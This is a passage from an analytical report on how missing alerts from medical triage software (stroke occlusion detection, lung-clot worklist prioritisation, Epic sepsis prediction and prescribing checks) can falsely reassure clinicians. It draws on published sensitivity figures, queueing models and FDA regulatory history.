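The letter is weak evidence about how much harm has occurred. FDA did not describe the real-world information, name a hospital or product, or report how many cases of misuse or injury there were, and it wrote only of the "potential" for harm. It also did not distinguish between kinds of misuse. A doctor who treats a notification as a diagnosis and a team that stands down because none arrived are both misusing the software, but preventing these mistakes requires quite different precautions. The letter shows that FDA considered the risk serious enough to warn providers nationwide, but not how common false reassurance was.

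In Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, the neuroradiologist Vivek Bansal plausibly suggested that any over-reliance may come from people trying to do the right thing for the patient very quickly. Tracing small, branching arteries from slice to slice is slow, and particularly hard on a smartphone in a bright room. Specialists who operate on these arteries know them well but may not examine the CT images as closely as a radiologist would. If so, a specialist's check of an unflagged scan on a phone is a poor substitute for the full reading.

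### Which arteries the software covers

The front of the brain gets most of its blood from the internal carotid arteries, which run up through the neck. Each one feeds a middle cerebral artery. The first stretch of that artery is called M1, and the branches it then splits into are called M2. The vertebral and basilar arteries supply the back of the brain and the brainstem.

Programs with the same job differ in which of these arteries they check. Qure.ai's qER-CTA assesses the internal carotid and M1, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Clears AI Software for Large Vessel Occlusion Detection on CT Angiography*. Methinks CTA Stroke also covers M2, according to Practical Neurology's *FDA Clears AI Software Tool for Automated Detection of LVOs*. A clot in M2 is somewhat less likely when Methinks CTA Stroke sends no notification, but a missing notification from qER-CTA doesn't change that likelihood.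 A doctor who moves between hospitals that use different programs could easily misinterpret a missing notification.

The study that FDA added to its letter, Kunst and colleagues' *Real-World Performance of Large Vessel Occlusion Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer-Aided Triage and Notification* (2023), looked back at consecutive emergency stroke scans from two hospitals, each using a different program. The researchers calculated sensitivity three times, counting more arteries each time.

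| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's sensitivity | 97% (internal carotid and middle cerebral) | 87.8% (arteries not specified) |
| Measured, internal carotid and M1 | 85.3% | 90.7% |
| Measured, with M2 added | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Measured, all proximal arteries | 59.9% | 59.4% |
| Scans with no result | 79 of 704 | 20 of 642 |

The programs did reasonably well on the most central arteries, and hospital B's program did better than its manufacturer had claimed. But when Kunst and colleagues counted every proximal artery, each program missed about two in five occlusions. Hospital A had no result for 11% of its scans, compared with 3% at hospital B.

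A doctor who knows only the manufacturer's figures can badly underestimate the risk that an unflagged patient has a blocked artery. Suppose that 15% of hospital A's stroke patients have an occlusion in one of the proximal arteries. If the manufacturer's sensitivity of 97% and specificity of 95.6% applied to all those arteries, an unflagged patient would have a risk of about 0.6%, or one in 180. With the measured sensitivity of 59.9%, and assuming that specificity stays at the 91.9% measured for the internal carotid and M1, the risk is about 7%, or one in 14, which few stroke doctors would consider low enough to stand a team down.

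With the wider count, a much shorter delay for unflagged patients would also cancel out the software's benefit. Suppose, for illustration, that a notification brings treatment forward by 15 minutes. At a sensitivity of 87.8%, unflagged patients with an occlusion would have to wait an extra 108 minutes before the average patient with an occlusion was worse off. At 59.9%, an extra 22 minutes would be enough. Even this comparison understates the harm if some of the missed patients get no treatment, because minutes of delay don't properly measure that loss.

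The true sensitivity may be even lower, because Kunst and colleagues treated the original radiology report as the correct answer. If the software and the radiologist both missed an occlusion, the study counted the scan as correctly unflagged. It therefore could not identify cases in which a missing notification might have contributed to the radiologist's error.

### More recent results

Kunst and colleagues studied older versions of the software, and manufacturers have since extended some programs to more arteries. Practical Neurology reports a sensitivity of 98.2% for Methinks CTA Stroke, though the figure comes from the company's own validation test. Independent results are lower. *Diagnostic Test Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Large Vessel Occlusion*, which combined 11 articles published before February 2025, reports a pooled sensitivity of 87% (95% confidence interval 76% to 93%).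 By its figures, a missing notification reduces the odds of an occlusion to about a seventh of their previous level. At a base rate of 15%, that leaves a residual risk of about 2.4%, with a confidence interval of roughly 0.5% to 4%. Results also varied widely between studies, so the pooled figure may not describe any particular hospital.

Published studies continue to show weaker detection beyond M1. The review *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery* cites a multi-center evaluation with a sensitivity of 69.2% for M2 occlusions and more than 87.3% for M1 occlusions, and notes that patients with the more distant clots may still benefit from treatment. In *Performance of Automated Algorithm in Large and Medium Vessel Occlusion Detection*, a commercial program did well on large occlusions at the front of the brain but worse on those at the back.

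Comparisons between products can leave out the cases that the software failed to process. Diagnostic Imaging's *Comparative AI Study Shows Merits of RapidAI LVO Software in Stroke Detection* reports a conference study of 1,525 stroke patients in which Rapid LVO detected 33% more large vessel occlusions than Viz LVO. The study counted only blockages or severe narrowing in the internal carotid and M1. It also excluded 33 cases because of problems with AI processing, according to NeurologyLive's *RapidAI Outperforms Viz.ai Detecting Large Vessel Occlusion*. Those rules are fair for ranking two programs, but a stroke team cannot exclude a patient because the software failed.

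No published count of patients harmed by a missing stroke notification seems to exist, and the US reporting system is unlikely to produce one. The American College of Radiology (2026) describes FDA's adverse-event database, MAUDE, as passive and driven by complaints. The college says radiologists who disagree with an AI result rarely interrupt their work to file a complaint, and instead put their own conclusion in the radiology report and move on. A small number of complaints to MAUDE would therefore be poor evidence that the software is safe. Cases in which the radiologist also missed the occlusion are harder to count, because nobody disagreed with the software.

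### The attempt to remove premarket review

To sell a new triage program in the US, a manufacturer normally has to submit a 510(k), a notification showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In October 2025 the company Harrison.ai petitioned FDA to waive this step for four types of radiology software (docket FDA-2025-P-5560). According to FDA's request for comments (FDA, 2025), the waiver would cover triage programs from any company that already had clearance for one. In return, each company would have to train users and monitor the product after release.

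Harrison.ai argued that the existing process keeps useful software from patients. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, it describes manufacturers removing findings and narrowing a product's uses in response to FDA's feedback. This is a serious argument about missing outputs, because if review leads a company to sell software that checks for three conditions when it could check for 30, clinicians get no warning about the other 27. The company also points to rural hospitals, where nobody may read a night-time X-ray until much later.

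Most commenters opposed the petition. RSNA (2026), the Radiological Society of North America, argued that success with one product does not predict success with another, because performance depends on the disease, the type of scan and the patients. It also warned that AI failures "may be silent", producing missed findings or wrong triage rather than the visible breakdown of an ordinary device. The American College of Radiology did not reject the idea outright but asked for stricter conditions, including participation in an independent national registry. It also pointed out that public summaries of 510(k) submissions are the main source of information about a product's performance and limits. Exempt products would have no such summary, so hospitals choosing stroke software would find it harder to learn which arteries a program covers.

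FDA denied the petition on April 1, 2026. When considering an exemption, it weighs whether users can readily detect a harmful change in the device before it hurts anyone. Harrison.ai had claimed that radiologists could do so by looking at the images. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that FDA replied that the true diagnosis may not be known before the software's output has led to a mistake. FDA also noted that, over several years, it had put on hold every submission it eventually cleared under one detection product code, in each case partly because of problems with performance testing, and that many of those companies already had a cleared product. Harrison.ai reads the same statistic as a sign that FDA asks for too much. The figure alone doesn't show which of them is right, but it weakens the assumption that a company with one clearance needs no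 checking on its next submission.

New triage programs therefore still need a 510(k). FDA suggested that companies use predetermined change control plans, which let them get the agency's agreement to certain future updates in advance. Harrison.ai now wants FDA to accept standalone performance studies as the main evidence for radiology AI, in place of studies in which doctors read scans with and without the software. Standalone studies can measure how many occlusions a program misses but, because they involve no doctors, not whether a stroke team stands down when the program sends no alert.

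## Lung-clot triage: what happens to unflagged scans

The stroke programs send an alert to a specialist's phone. Software for lung clots often changes the order in which radiologists read scans, so a patient whose clot it misses can wait longer than they would have without the software.

A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot lodged in the arteries of the lungs, often after travelling from a vein in the leg or pelvis. More than 30% of untreated patients die, compared with fewer than 10% of treated patients, according to *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026). Doctors who suspect a clot order a CT angiogram of the lungs, which shows clots as dark gaps in the dye. A radiologist then searches hundreds of images for these gaps.

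*Artificial Intelligence Reduces Turnaround Time For Interpretation of CT Angiograms* (Batra, Xi and Peshock, 2023) describes how a university hospital used triage software for lung angiograms. The radiologists' queue originally ranked each scan by the doctor's order: stat (meaning immediately), urgent or routine. The hospital then began sending its lung angiograms to a program from the company Aidoc, which returned its results to the queue. Flagged scans moved to the top, while unflagged scans kept their original rank and still got the full reading that the US rule on triage software requires.

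### How a missed clot loses its place

Suppose a radiologist spends ten minutes on each scan and has five waiting. The third shows a clot that the software has missed. That patient waits 20 minutes if the radiologist reads the scans in order of arrival, but 40 minutes if the software flags the fourth and fifth scans and moves them to the front.

| Scan | Software's result | Wait in order of arrival | Wait after reordering |
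|---|---|---|---|
| First | Unflagged, no clot | 0 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Second | Unflagged, no clot | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Third | Unflagged, clot missed | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Fourth | Flagged | 30 minutes | 0 minutes |
| Fifth | Flagged | 40 minutes | 10 minutes |

The waits add up to 100 minutes in both columns. Reordering gives the radiologist no extra time, so every minute saved for the flagged patients is added to other patients' waits. That is a good trade when the other patients are healthy, but the third patient also has a clot. Even if the radiologist spots it as soon as the scan is opened, that patient has waited 20 minutes longer because of the reordering.

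This can happen even when the flagged scans contain no clots. With sensitivity and specificity both at 90% and a base rate of 15%, about 39% of flags would be false alarms, and a false alarm delays the third patient as much as a real clot does.

### A model of the queue

In a real hospital, scans arrive at irregular intervals and some take much longer to read than others. In *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023), Thompson, Levine and colleagues at the FDA used queueing theory to calculate average waits under these conditions.

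In the simplest version of their model, one radiologist reads scans that arrive at random. Without software, the radiologist takes them in order of arrival. With it, the radiologist reads all the flagged scans first and even breaks off halfway through an unflagged scan when a new flag appears. A patient whose disease the software has missed waits with the healthy patients. If s is the software's sensitivity, the average wait for patients with the disease is

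average wait = s × (wait if flagged) + (1 − s) × (wait if unflagged)

Thompson and colleagues give an example in which 10% of patients have the disease, a scan takes ten minutes on average and the radiologist is busy 80% of the time. The software has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 88%, and it saves patients with the disease about 36 minutes on average. The table uses the same model to show results separately for flagged and missed patients, and adds a quieter and a busier department.

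| Share of time the radiologist is busy | Wait without software | Wait if flagged | Wait if missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4 minutes | 1 minute | 5 minutes |
| 80% | 40 minutes | 2 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 90% | 90 minutes | 2 minutes | 112 minutes |

The software saves the most time in a busy department, but patients whose clots it misses are also delayed the most there. When the department is 80% busy, 19 out of every 20 patients with a lung clot wait about 38 minutes less, and the other, whose scan isn't flagged, waits ten minutes longer.

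An average saving therefore provides almost no evidence about the patients the software misses. In this model, the average improves whenever the software flags sick patients more often than healthy ones. A program that caught only half the cases would still cut the average wait by about 16 minutes, even though the patients it missed would wait seven minutes longer than before.

### What happened in hospitals

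In *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025) tested the model against records of 11,252 lung angiograms from one academic hospital, taken before and after the hospital installed Aidoc's program. For scans with a clot, the average time from the end of the scan to the first report fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes in working hours, a saving of 22.2 minutes (95% confidence interval 5.9 to 38.6). Outside working hours the saving was 2.8 minutes and not statistically significant. The interval ran from 11 minutes slower to 17 minutes faster, so the study doesn't rule out a useful saving in those hours.

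The model had predicted savings of 29.6 and 2.1 minutes, mainly because new scans of all kinds arrived every 2.2 minutes in working hours and every 3.2 minutes outside them. The match is less impressive than it looks because the prediction assumed three radiologists. The hospital typically had three or four, and with four the model predicts almost no saving in working hours. The researchers also dropped 5,327 scans, about a third of the original total, because the recorded end of the scan came after the report. Staff entered that time by hand, and a late entry was most likely to fall after the report when the report was quick. The study may therefore have lost many of its fastest reports.

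If the software was as sensitive as in the company's own test (90.6%), it would have missed about 100 of the 1,060 clots scanned after installation. The published averages include these patients but don't show how long they waited. An average saving of 22.2 minutes could mean that flagged patients waited 24.5 minutes less and missed patients waited as long as before, or that flagged patients waited about 31 minutes less and missed patients waited an hour longer.

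The first possibility is probably closer to the truth, because these radiologists read many other kinds of image. Scans with a lung clot made up only 0.3% of their work. On the figures that Thompson and colleagues used in the model, the software would have flagged about one image study in 200, including false alarms. Moving so few scans up the queue would delay a missed patient by well under a minute. The patient's main loss would be the half hour or so that a flag would have saved.

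Displacement matters more when software flags a large part of the queue. In *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020) simulated a hospital in Hamburg where a program checked chest X-rays for eight findings. In total, 69% of patients had at least one of them. The most urgent was pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung and can collapse it. Prioritization cut the average time to a report for pneumothorax from 80.1 to 35.6 minutes, but the longest time rose from 890 to 1,178 minutes, nearly 20 hours, because cases the program missed could sink to the end of the queue.

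When Baltruschat and colleagues made the AI more sensitive, the share of missed pneumothoraxes fell from 18% to 5%, but the false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 20% and the longest time increased to 1,293 minutes, presumably because more false alarms stood ahead of the few cases still missed. Moving any X-ray that had waited too long to the front of the queue worked better. It cut the longest time to 979 minutes and added only three minutes to the average. Each maximum is the single worst case among tens of thousands of simulated pneumothoraxes, so it shows how bad a miss can be rather than what usually happens.

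In a study by Batra and colleagues, routine lung scans waited an average of 13 minutes if the software flagged them and 68 minutes (confidence interval 47 to 97) if it did not. Before the software was introduced, routine scans waited an average of 59 minutes (48 to 71). The nine-minute increase is consistent with flagged scans pushing unflagged ones back in the queue, but it could easily be chance, since the confidence intervals overlap heavily. Most of the unflagged patients had no clot, but a patient whose clot was missed would have waited among them. The software made no significant difference to urgent or stat scans, which already had priority. A miss therefore probably adds the most delay when the doctor did not think the scan was urgent, because only a flag would have moved it forward.

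### Scans that never reached the software

Batra also led a larger study, described in Yee's *AI reduces report turnaround time for PE-positive CTPA exams*. It compared 1,335 lung angiograms from before the software was installed with 1,166 from October 2019 to March 2020, when it was in use. The software moved 148 of the 1,166 up the queue, and the average wait for scans with a clot fell from 33.4 to 21.4 minutes. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers excluded another 223 scans from the second period because their images had failed to transfer automatically to the software.

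This exclusion makes sense in a study of how reordering affects scans the software has analyzed. But in the hospital's queue, those 223 scans had no flag, just like the 1,018 that the software had analyzed and not flagged. Nearly one in five unflagged scans had therefore never been through the software.

If clots were as common among the 223 patients as among the others (12.3%), about 27 of them had one. At the company's stated sensitivity, the software would have missed about 13 clots in the scans it did analyze. The failed transfers would have left about twice as many patients with clots unflagged as the software's own errors did. This comparison is uncertain because Batra and colleagues found a lower sensitivity than earlier studies had. If the sensitivity was below about 81%, the software's errors left more patients with clots unflagged than the failed transfers did.

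These failures happened in 2019 and 2020, and the connections between hospitals and software may well have improved since. But in the health system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, 14% of the scans made after installation also had no AI prediction. Some of these gaps may reflect problems in matching the hospital's records with the vendor's.

### A grey indicator and 97% agreement

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied 117,063 lung angiograms read by 389 radiologists from 2012 to 2024, during which eight sites adopted a triage program. When the program detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and displayed a bright orange alert. Otherwise, the scan kept its place and got a grey indicator. Unlike a missing output, the grey indicator showed that the program had processed the scan. It was also easier to take as a judgement that the patient had no clot.

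The reordering itself seems to have mattered little at these sites. For the median radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after the scan was open. Patients waited an average of 3.78 hours from order to diagnosis when only the radiologist detected the clot, and 3.61 hours when the program detected it too. The times varied so much that this ten-minute gap could easily be chance. The comparison also leaves out clots that nobody found. The more serious risk was that radiologists would search less carefully when they saw grey.

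Radiologists agreed with the program 97% of the time when it predicted no clot and 84% of the time when it flagged one. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative results more readily than positive ones. The agreement rates do not show that radiologists trusted the grey indicator too much.

In the earlier triage example, where 15% of patients had the disease, about 2% of the unflagged patients had it (150 of 7,800). If the disease was a lung clot, a radiologist who ignored the program and never made a mistake would agree with 98.1% of its negative results. The same radiologist would agree with only 61% of its flags, because the other 39% would be false alarms. Careful reading would therefore produce a large gap between the two rates.

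The rate for negative results also barely changes when the reading gets much worse.

| Radiologist's reading of the 7,800 unflagged scans | Clots found, out of 150 | Agreement with the program |
|---|---|---|
| Finds every clot and raises no false alarms | 150 | 98.1% |
| Finds half the clots and raises no false alarms | 75 | 99.0% |
| Finds half the clots and wrongly reports one in 1% of healthy patients | 75 | 98.1% |
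| Accepts every negative result | 0 | 100% |

Relying entirely on the program raises agreement by only two percentage points, and a radiologist who misses half the clots can have the same agreement rate as a perfect one.

The real figures differ somewhat from this example. The 97% is an average across radiologists, which gives someone who read a handful of scans as much weight as someone who read a thousand. If every scan is weighted equally, radiologists agreed with about 98% of negative results. They diagnosed clots in only about 10% of scans, and the program flagged so few scans that its specificity must have been well above 90%. If its sensitivity was 90%, a perfect reader would have agreed with nearly 99% of its negative results.

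Radiologists reported clots in about 850 scans with a grey indicator, so they did not accept it automatically. But if the program and the radiologist both missed a clot, the study counted the scan as an agreement. If they both missed clots in another 850 scans, the agreement rate would be the same, but radiologists would have found only half of the clots that the program missed.

The changes over time are slightly more informative. Radiologists rejected about 30% of the program's flags in the first year and 12% by the second, while their average disagreement with negative results stayed at 2% to 3% for five years. Growing reliance on the grey indicator should have reduced that disagreement, unless the program was also missing more clots. However, the median radiologist's disagreement with negative results did fall, which could reflect growing reliance or fewer false alarms by the radiologists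 themselves.

### What an independent reading would need to include

To find the clots that both the radiologist and the program missed, experts would have to reread a random sample of scans with a grey indicator, including those the radiologist had called clear. Ideally, two experienced chest radiologists would read each scan without seeing the program's result or the original report, and a third would settle any disagreement. Follow-up scans are a poor substitute because a clot on a second scan may be new, and few patients have a second scan soon after the first. When the radiologist and the program had agreed that there was no clot, 96.5% of patients had no second scan within 30 days.

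The sample would have to be large. If 2% of the unflagged scans contain a clot, the experts would need to read about 5,000 to find 100 clots. They could then estimate, to within about ten percentage points, the share that the original radiologists had caught.

Even then, a low share would not prove that the grey indicator was to blame, since the clots that software misses may be small or faint enough to be hard for anyone to see. Researchers could run the program on scans from before it was installed, select those it does not flag, and have the same experts reread them. If radiologists had caught 80% of the clots in that group and only 60% once they could see the indicator, over-trust would be a plausible explanation. A heavier workload would be another, because each radiologist's monthly number of lung angiograms nearly doubled between the two periods. Researchers could separate these explanations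 by hiding the indicator on a random selection of current scans.

In a study of 1,436 patients by Rothenberg and colleagues, described in AuntMinnie's *How effective is AI for detecting PE on CTPA studies?*, radiologists missed 12.3% of clots without AI and 6.1% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. As in breast screening, radiologists can miss fewer cases overall while missing more of those the software doesn't flag. If the software missed 10% of the clots, the 6.1% that radiologists missed could all have been among them, which would mean that radiologists overlooked about three in five of the unflagged clots.

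## Sepsis and prescribing alerts that do not fire

Software for mammograms and CT scans analyzes each image once, so its result does not change afterwards. Sepsis software monitors patients throughout their hospital stay, so a patient with no alert at noon may have an alert an hour later.

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It can begin before a patient arrives at the hospital or weeks into a stay. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that associates each hour's delay in treatment with a 4% increase in deaths. The early signs, such as fever, a fast pulse and confusion, have many other causes, so hospitals want software to help detect it.

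### Scores that change every 15 minutes

One of the most widely used programs comes from Epic, which sells electronic health record systems. Every 15 minutes, the program calculates a score for each patient from their age, vital signs, laboratory results, medication and other data in the record. Staff get an alert if the score reaches the hospital's threshold.

No negative result ever arrives. Stroke software finishes with a scan within minutes, but sepsis software doesn't finish until the patient leaves.

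Suppose a nurse opens a patient's record at 10:00, when the patient's score is 3, and sees no alert because the threshold is 6. Blood results arrive at 10:10, and the score rises to 7 at 10:15. In the two Texas emergency departments discussed below, the alert appeared only when somebody opened the patient's record. If nobody does so until 11:40, the patient has a high score for 85 minutes without anyone knowing, and the nurse may still remember that the patient had no alert.

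The score also depends on what staff have entered. In the hospitals that Dutta and colleagues studied, the software treated patients as breathing room air if their records had no entry for oxygen. The score would therefore make a patient look healthier than they were if they were already on oxygen but their nurse had not yet recorded it.

The inputs to Epic's first model included antibiotics, which doctors order when they already suspect an infection. Dutta and colleagues cite a study by Kamran and colleagues in which the model's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, no better than guesswork, when the researchers used only scores from before treatment began. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* argues that the model had learned to detect clinicians' suspicion instead of the illness. If so, a missing alert partly meant that no doctor had suspected sepsis yet. A doctor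 reassured by the missing alert would be treating their own lack of suspicion as independent evidence.

### Two emergency departments in 2023

Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments*, 2024) tested this first model on all adult visits to two public emergency departments in Houston during 2023. They followed each patient through any hospital stay after the visit, and call the visit and stay together an encounter.

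| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 2,253 | 4,930 | 7,183 |
| No alert | 3,180 | 135,522 | 138,702 |
| Total | 5,433 | 140,452 | 145,885 |

About 59% of the encounters with sepsis had no alert (3,180 of 5,433). These missed cases made up only 2.3% of the 138,702 encounters without an alert, so an administrator who saw only that figure might think the system was working well.

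Sepsis occurred in only 3.7% of all encounters, and the absence of an alert lowered the odds of sepsis by only about 40%. That is weak evidence for a doctor who already has a reason to suspect it. Ostermayer and colleagues also simulated an alert that fired at random, and its negative predictive value was 98%, about the same as the real alert's.

Even the 2.3% may be too low, because the researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered a blood culture and antibiotics. A clinician had therefore recognised a possible infection in all 3,180 of the unalerted patients with sepsis, so the missing alert did not stop doctors from treating them. But the researchers, like Kunst and colleagues in their stroke study, counted patients missed by both the software and the doctors as correctly unalerted, and false reassurance would have harmed those patients most.

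The study also reports a much lower sensitivity, 14.7%, for sepsis that began within six hours after an alert. This is the 550 encounters that met that condition divided by 3,730, the total of those 550 and the 3,180 sepsis encounters with no alert. The calculation excludes another 1,703 encounters that had both sepsis and an alert, but in which sepsis did not begin within six hours after the alert. Including them lowers the sensitivity to about 10% (550 of 5,433). Both percentages measure how often the software gave a timely warning, whereas the 41% of sepsis encounters with an alert at any time includes warnings that came too late to be useful.

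Many alerts came too late. About half of the 2,253 alerts for patients with sepsis appeared before the sepsis began and half after, so the median lead time was zero. Individual lead times varied widely, with an 80% interval from minus 6 hours 42 minutes to 12 hours.

(The paper's counts do not quite agree. In one place 550 patients had an alert in the six hours before sepsis, and in another 1,126 did. The larger figure may really be the number with an alert at any time beforehand, which would fit the wide spread of lead times.)

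The software alerted doctors before sepsis began in 1,126 patients. It had given no warning by then in the other 4,307, or about 79% of cases, although the table counts a quarter of these as successes because an alert appeared later.

Ostermayer and colleagues showed that there were many opportunities for false reassurance, but they did not measure it. They did not compare how quickly doctors treated unalerted patients with how quickly they would have treated the same patients without the software.

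### The current version

In 2022, Epic released a second version of the model, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients' records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, but more than 100 organizations still used the first. In a statement in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic said the version that Wong and colleagues tested was its current one.

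Wong and colleagues compared the two versions across 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The new version did better at all four, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Its alerts came a median of 1.9 to 10.3 hours before sepsis, depending on the site. To compare sites fairly, the researchers set each threshold so that the software caught 60% of sepsis cases, which left 40% with no alert beforehand. Among patients with no alert, the risk of sepsis was between 1% and 3%, and the odds were somewhat less than half those for patients overall.

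The 60% figure leaves out some patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, because they vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count, who made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. If we count these patients as having no alert, as would have happened in practice, the software caught about 42% of Michigan's cases. At Emory, where the exclusion was smallest, it caught about 54%. Some of the excluded patients may have been so ill on arrival that nobody needed an alert, but the lack of an alert was not evidence that they were well.

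The 60% also covers a whole hospital stay, so a patient counts as caught if any score before the sepsis crossed the threshold. Wong and colleagues found that only 25% to 44% of individual scores from the last four hours before sepsis were above it. A doctor who checked the score at a random moment in those four hours would usually have found it below the threshold.

A hospital can lower the alert threshold to catch more cases. Dutta and colleagues ran the new version at nine hospitals in and around Boston without showing staff the results. At a threshold of 9 out of 100, it caught 82% of sepsis cases, but it would have produced an alert in 21% of all encounters, and only about one in nine of those alerts would have been correct. The results, including the number of missed cases, also depended on which of three official definitions of sepsis the researchers used.

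Hospitals often mute the software for some hours after an alert, so too many alerts can lead to missing ones. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) simulated this with records of 31,951 hospitalizations in the Boston area in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint from June. The new version of the sepsis model had an AUC of 0.62 when judged on individual scores, but 0.53 when alerts were muted for eight hours after each one. This is probably because patients who develop sepsis often have an early false alarm, which hides the later, correct one. A doctor who dismisses an alert at 9:00 may know that there will be no more alerts for eight hours, whatever the score, but a colleague who takes over at 15:00 may not know this.

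These figures are for a version that nobody had adapted to the local hospitals, so they may be worse than a well-run site would get. Measured per hospitalization, its sensitivity was 62% and its negative predictive value was 98.5%. The breakdown by age shows that negative predictive value is a poor guide to sensitivity.

| Age | Base rate of sepsis | Sensitivity | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
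| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35.2% | 0.5% |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 58.9% | 1.2% |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67.1% | 3.5% |

The software missed nearly two-thirds of the cases in the youngest group, and that group had the best negative predictive value, at 99.5%.

Epic's model for children is a more extreme example. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* reports a study of 166,943 emergency visits in New York in which the model flagged only 36% of the 189 children with sepsis, and 22% of the Black children who had it. The article says the negative predictive value was 99%, so clinicians "can be nearly certain" that a child without an alert doesn't have sepsis. But only about one child in 880 had sepsis, so clinicians could be nearly certain of that before checking for an alert. The absence of an alert lowered the risk only to about one in 1,360.

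The researchers warned that relying on such a model could give staff "a false sense of security" and delay the examination of children for whom it produced no alert. The warning was not a finding about how staff behaved. Epic replied that the study had used different criteria for sepsis from the model's own, and that an Atlanta health system gave children fluids faster after introducing the model. As with lung clots, treatment could be faster on average but still slower for the patients the software misses.

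### Four hours or seven to antibiotics

*Assessing the value of a real-time electronic screening algorithm* (Martin-Rico, Valdivia-Perez and colleagues, 2014) seems to show that delay directly. In the emergency department of a Spanish hospital, an alert fired when a patient's record contained at least two general signs of inflammation and at least one sign of a failing organ. Among patients with severe sepsis, the median time from arrival to antibiotics was 259 minutes if the alert had fired and 417 minutes if it had not.

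Martin-Rico and colleagues concluded that the alert had shortened the wait from seven hours to four. The figures support neither this conclusion nor the claim that a missing alert lengthened the wait from four hours to seven, because the two groups of patients were probably different from the start.

The signs that trigger the alert also lead doctors to suspect sepsis. Suppose doctors had ignored the alerts and given antibiotics after about four hours to patients with obvious signs and after about seven hours to patients with vague ones. If the alert fired only for obvious signs, the same gap would have appeared between patients with and without an alert, even though the alert had not affected anyone's treatment. This is confounding, in which a third factor (here, how easy the sepsis was to recognise) influences both the alert and the wait.

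Timing could widen the gap further. The wait was measured from the patient's arrival, so someone whose sepsis developed in the sixth hour would have a long wait even if doctors treated it at once. A delay in taking blood or recording blood pressure could also both prevent the alert and delay the antibiotics. The 417 minutes come from only about 35 patients, because there were 178 admissions for severe sepsis and the alert caught about 80% of them.

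As with the lung-clot software, researchers could get closer to an answer by running the rule on records from before the hospital introduced it. If the patients with sepsis who would not have triggered an alert also waited about seven hours then, the missing alert probably did no harm. If they waited only five, it would be reasonable to suspect false reassurance.

### An experiment with prescribing errors

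A randomized experiment avoids confounding because the experimenters decide when the alert fails. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) ran such an experiment with prescription-checking software in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. Unlike a missing sepsis alert, a missing warning from this software occurs at a definite moment, when a doctor enters a drug.

The participants were 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each worked through nine scenarios in a simulated prescribing system. Each scenario gave a short patient history and a list of medicines to prescribe. One medicine in each list was dangerous for that patient, for example because it interacted with another drug. A pharmacist rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal and five as serious. The students could look up any drug in a standard reference on the same screen.

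Each student had three scenarios with correct support, which warned only about the dangerous medicine, and three with incorrect support, which gave no warning about the dangerous medicine and a false warning about a safe one. The remaining scenarios had no support, and the experimenters told the students this and advised them to use the reference. They also told the students that the warnings were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, so students should always check.

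The scenarios also varied in complexity, with three medicines to prescribe in the simpler ones and eight in the complex ones. In some of the simpler scenarios, the system interrupted the students with a dose calculation. The table shows how often the students made omission errors, meaning they prescribed the dangerous medicine and did not correct the mistake.

| Scenario | No support | Correct support | Incorrect support |
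|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% |
| Simple, with interruption | 54.8% | 8.2% | 79.3% |
| Complex | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% |

Incorrect support raised omission errors by 33 percentage points in the simple scenarios, 25 in the interrupted ones and 27 in the complex ones, and all three increases were statistically significant. The students caught about half of the errors when working alone but between a fifth and a quarter with incorrect support, so they missed more than half of the errors they would otherwise have found.

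Neither complexity nor interruption significantly changed this effect, but that is only weak evidence that busy wards are no worse than quiet ones. Without support, the students did about as badly on the simple scenarios as on the complex ones, so the complex ones may not have been much harder. After an interruption, their half-finished prescriptions were still on the screen, so they could see where they had stopped.

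The experiment's more important limitation is that whenever the software failed to warn about the real error, it also gave a false warning about something else. Every scenario contained exactly one error, and correct support always produced exactly one warning. A student who noticed this pattern could have taken the false warning for the one error and stopped looking. But a student who checked the false warning and found it baseless had good reason to distrust the software and check the rest. The false warning could therefore have made omission errors either more or less common. Measuring the effect of silence alone would have required scenarios in which the software missed the error and gave no warnings. In the mammography experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, readers seemed to do worse with no marks than with marks in the wrong place, but the same may not be true of prescriptions.

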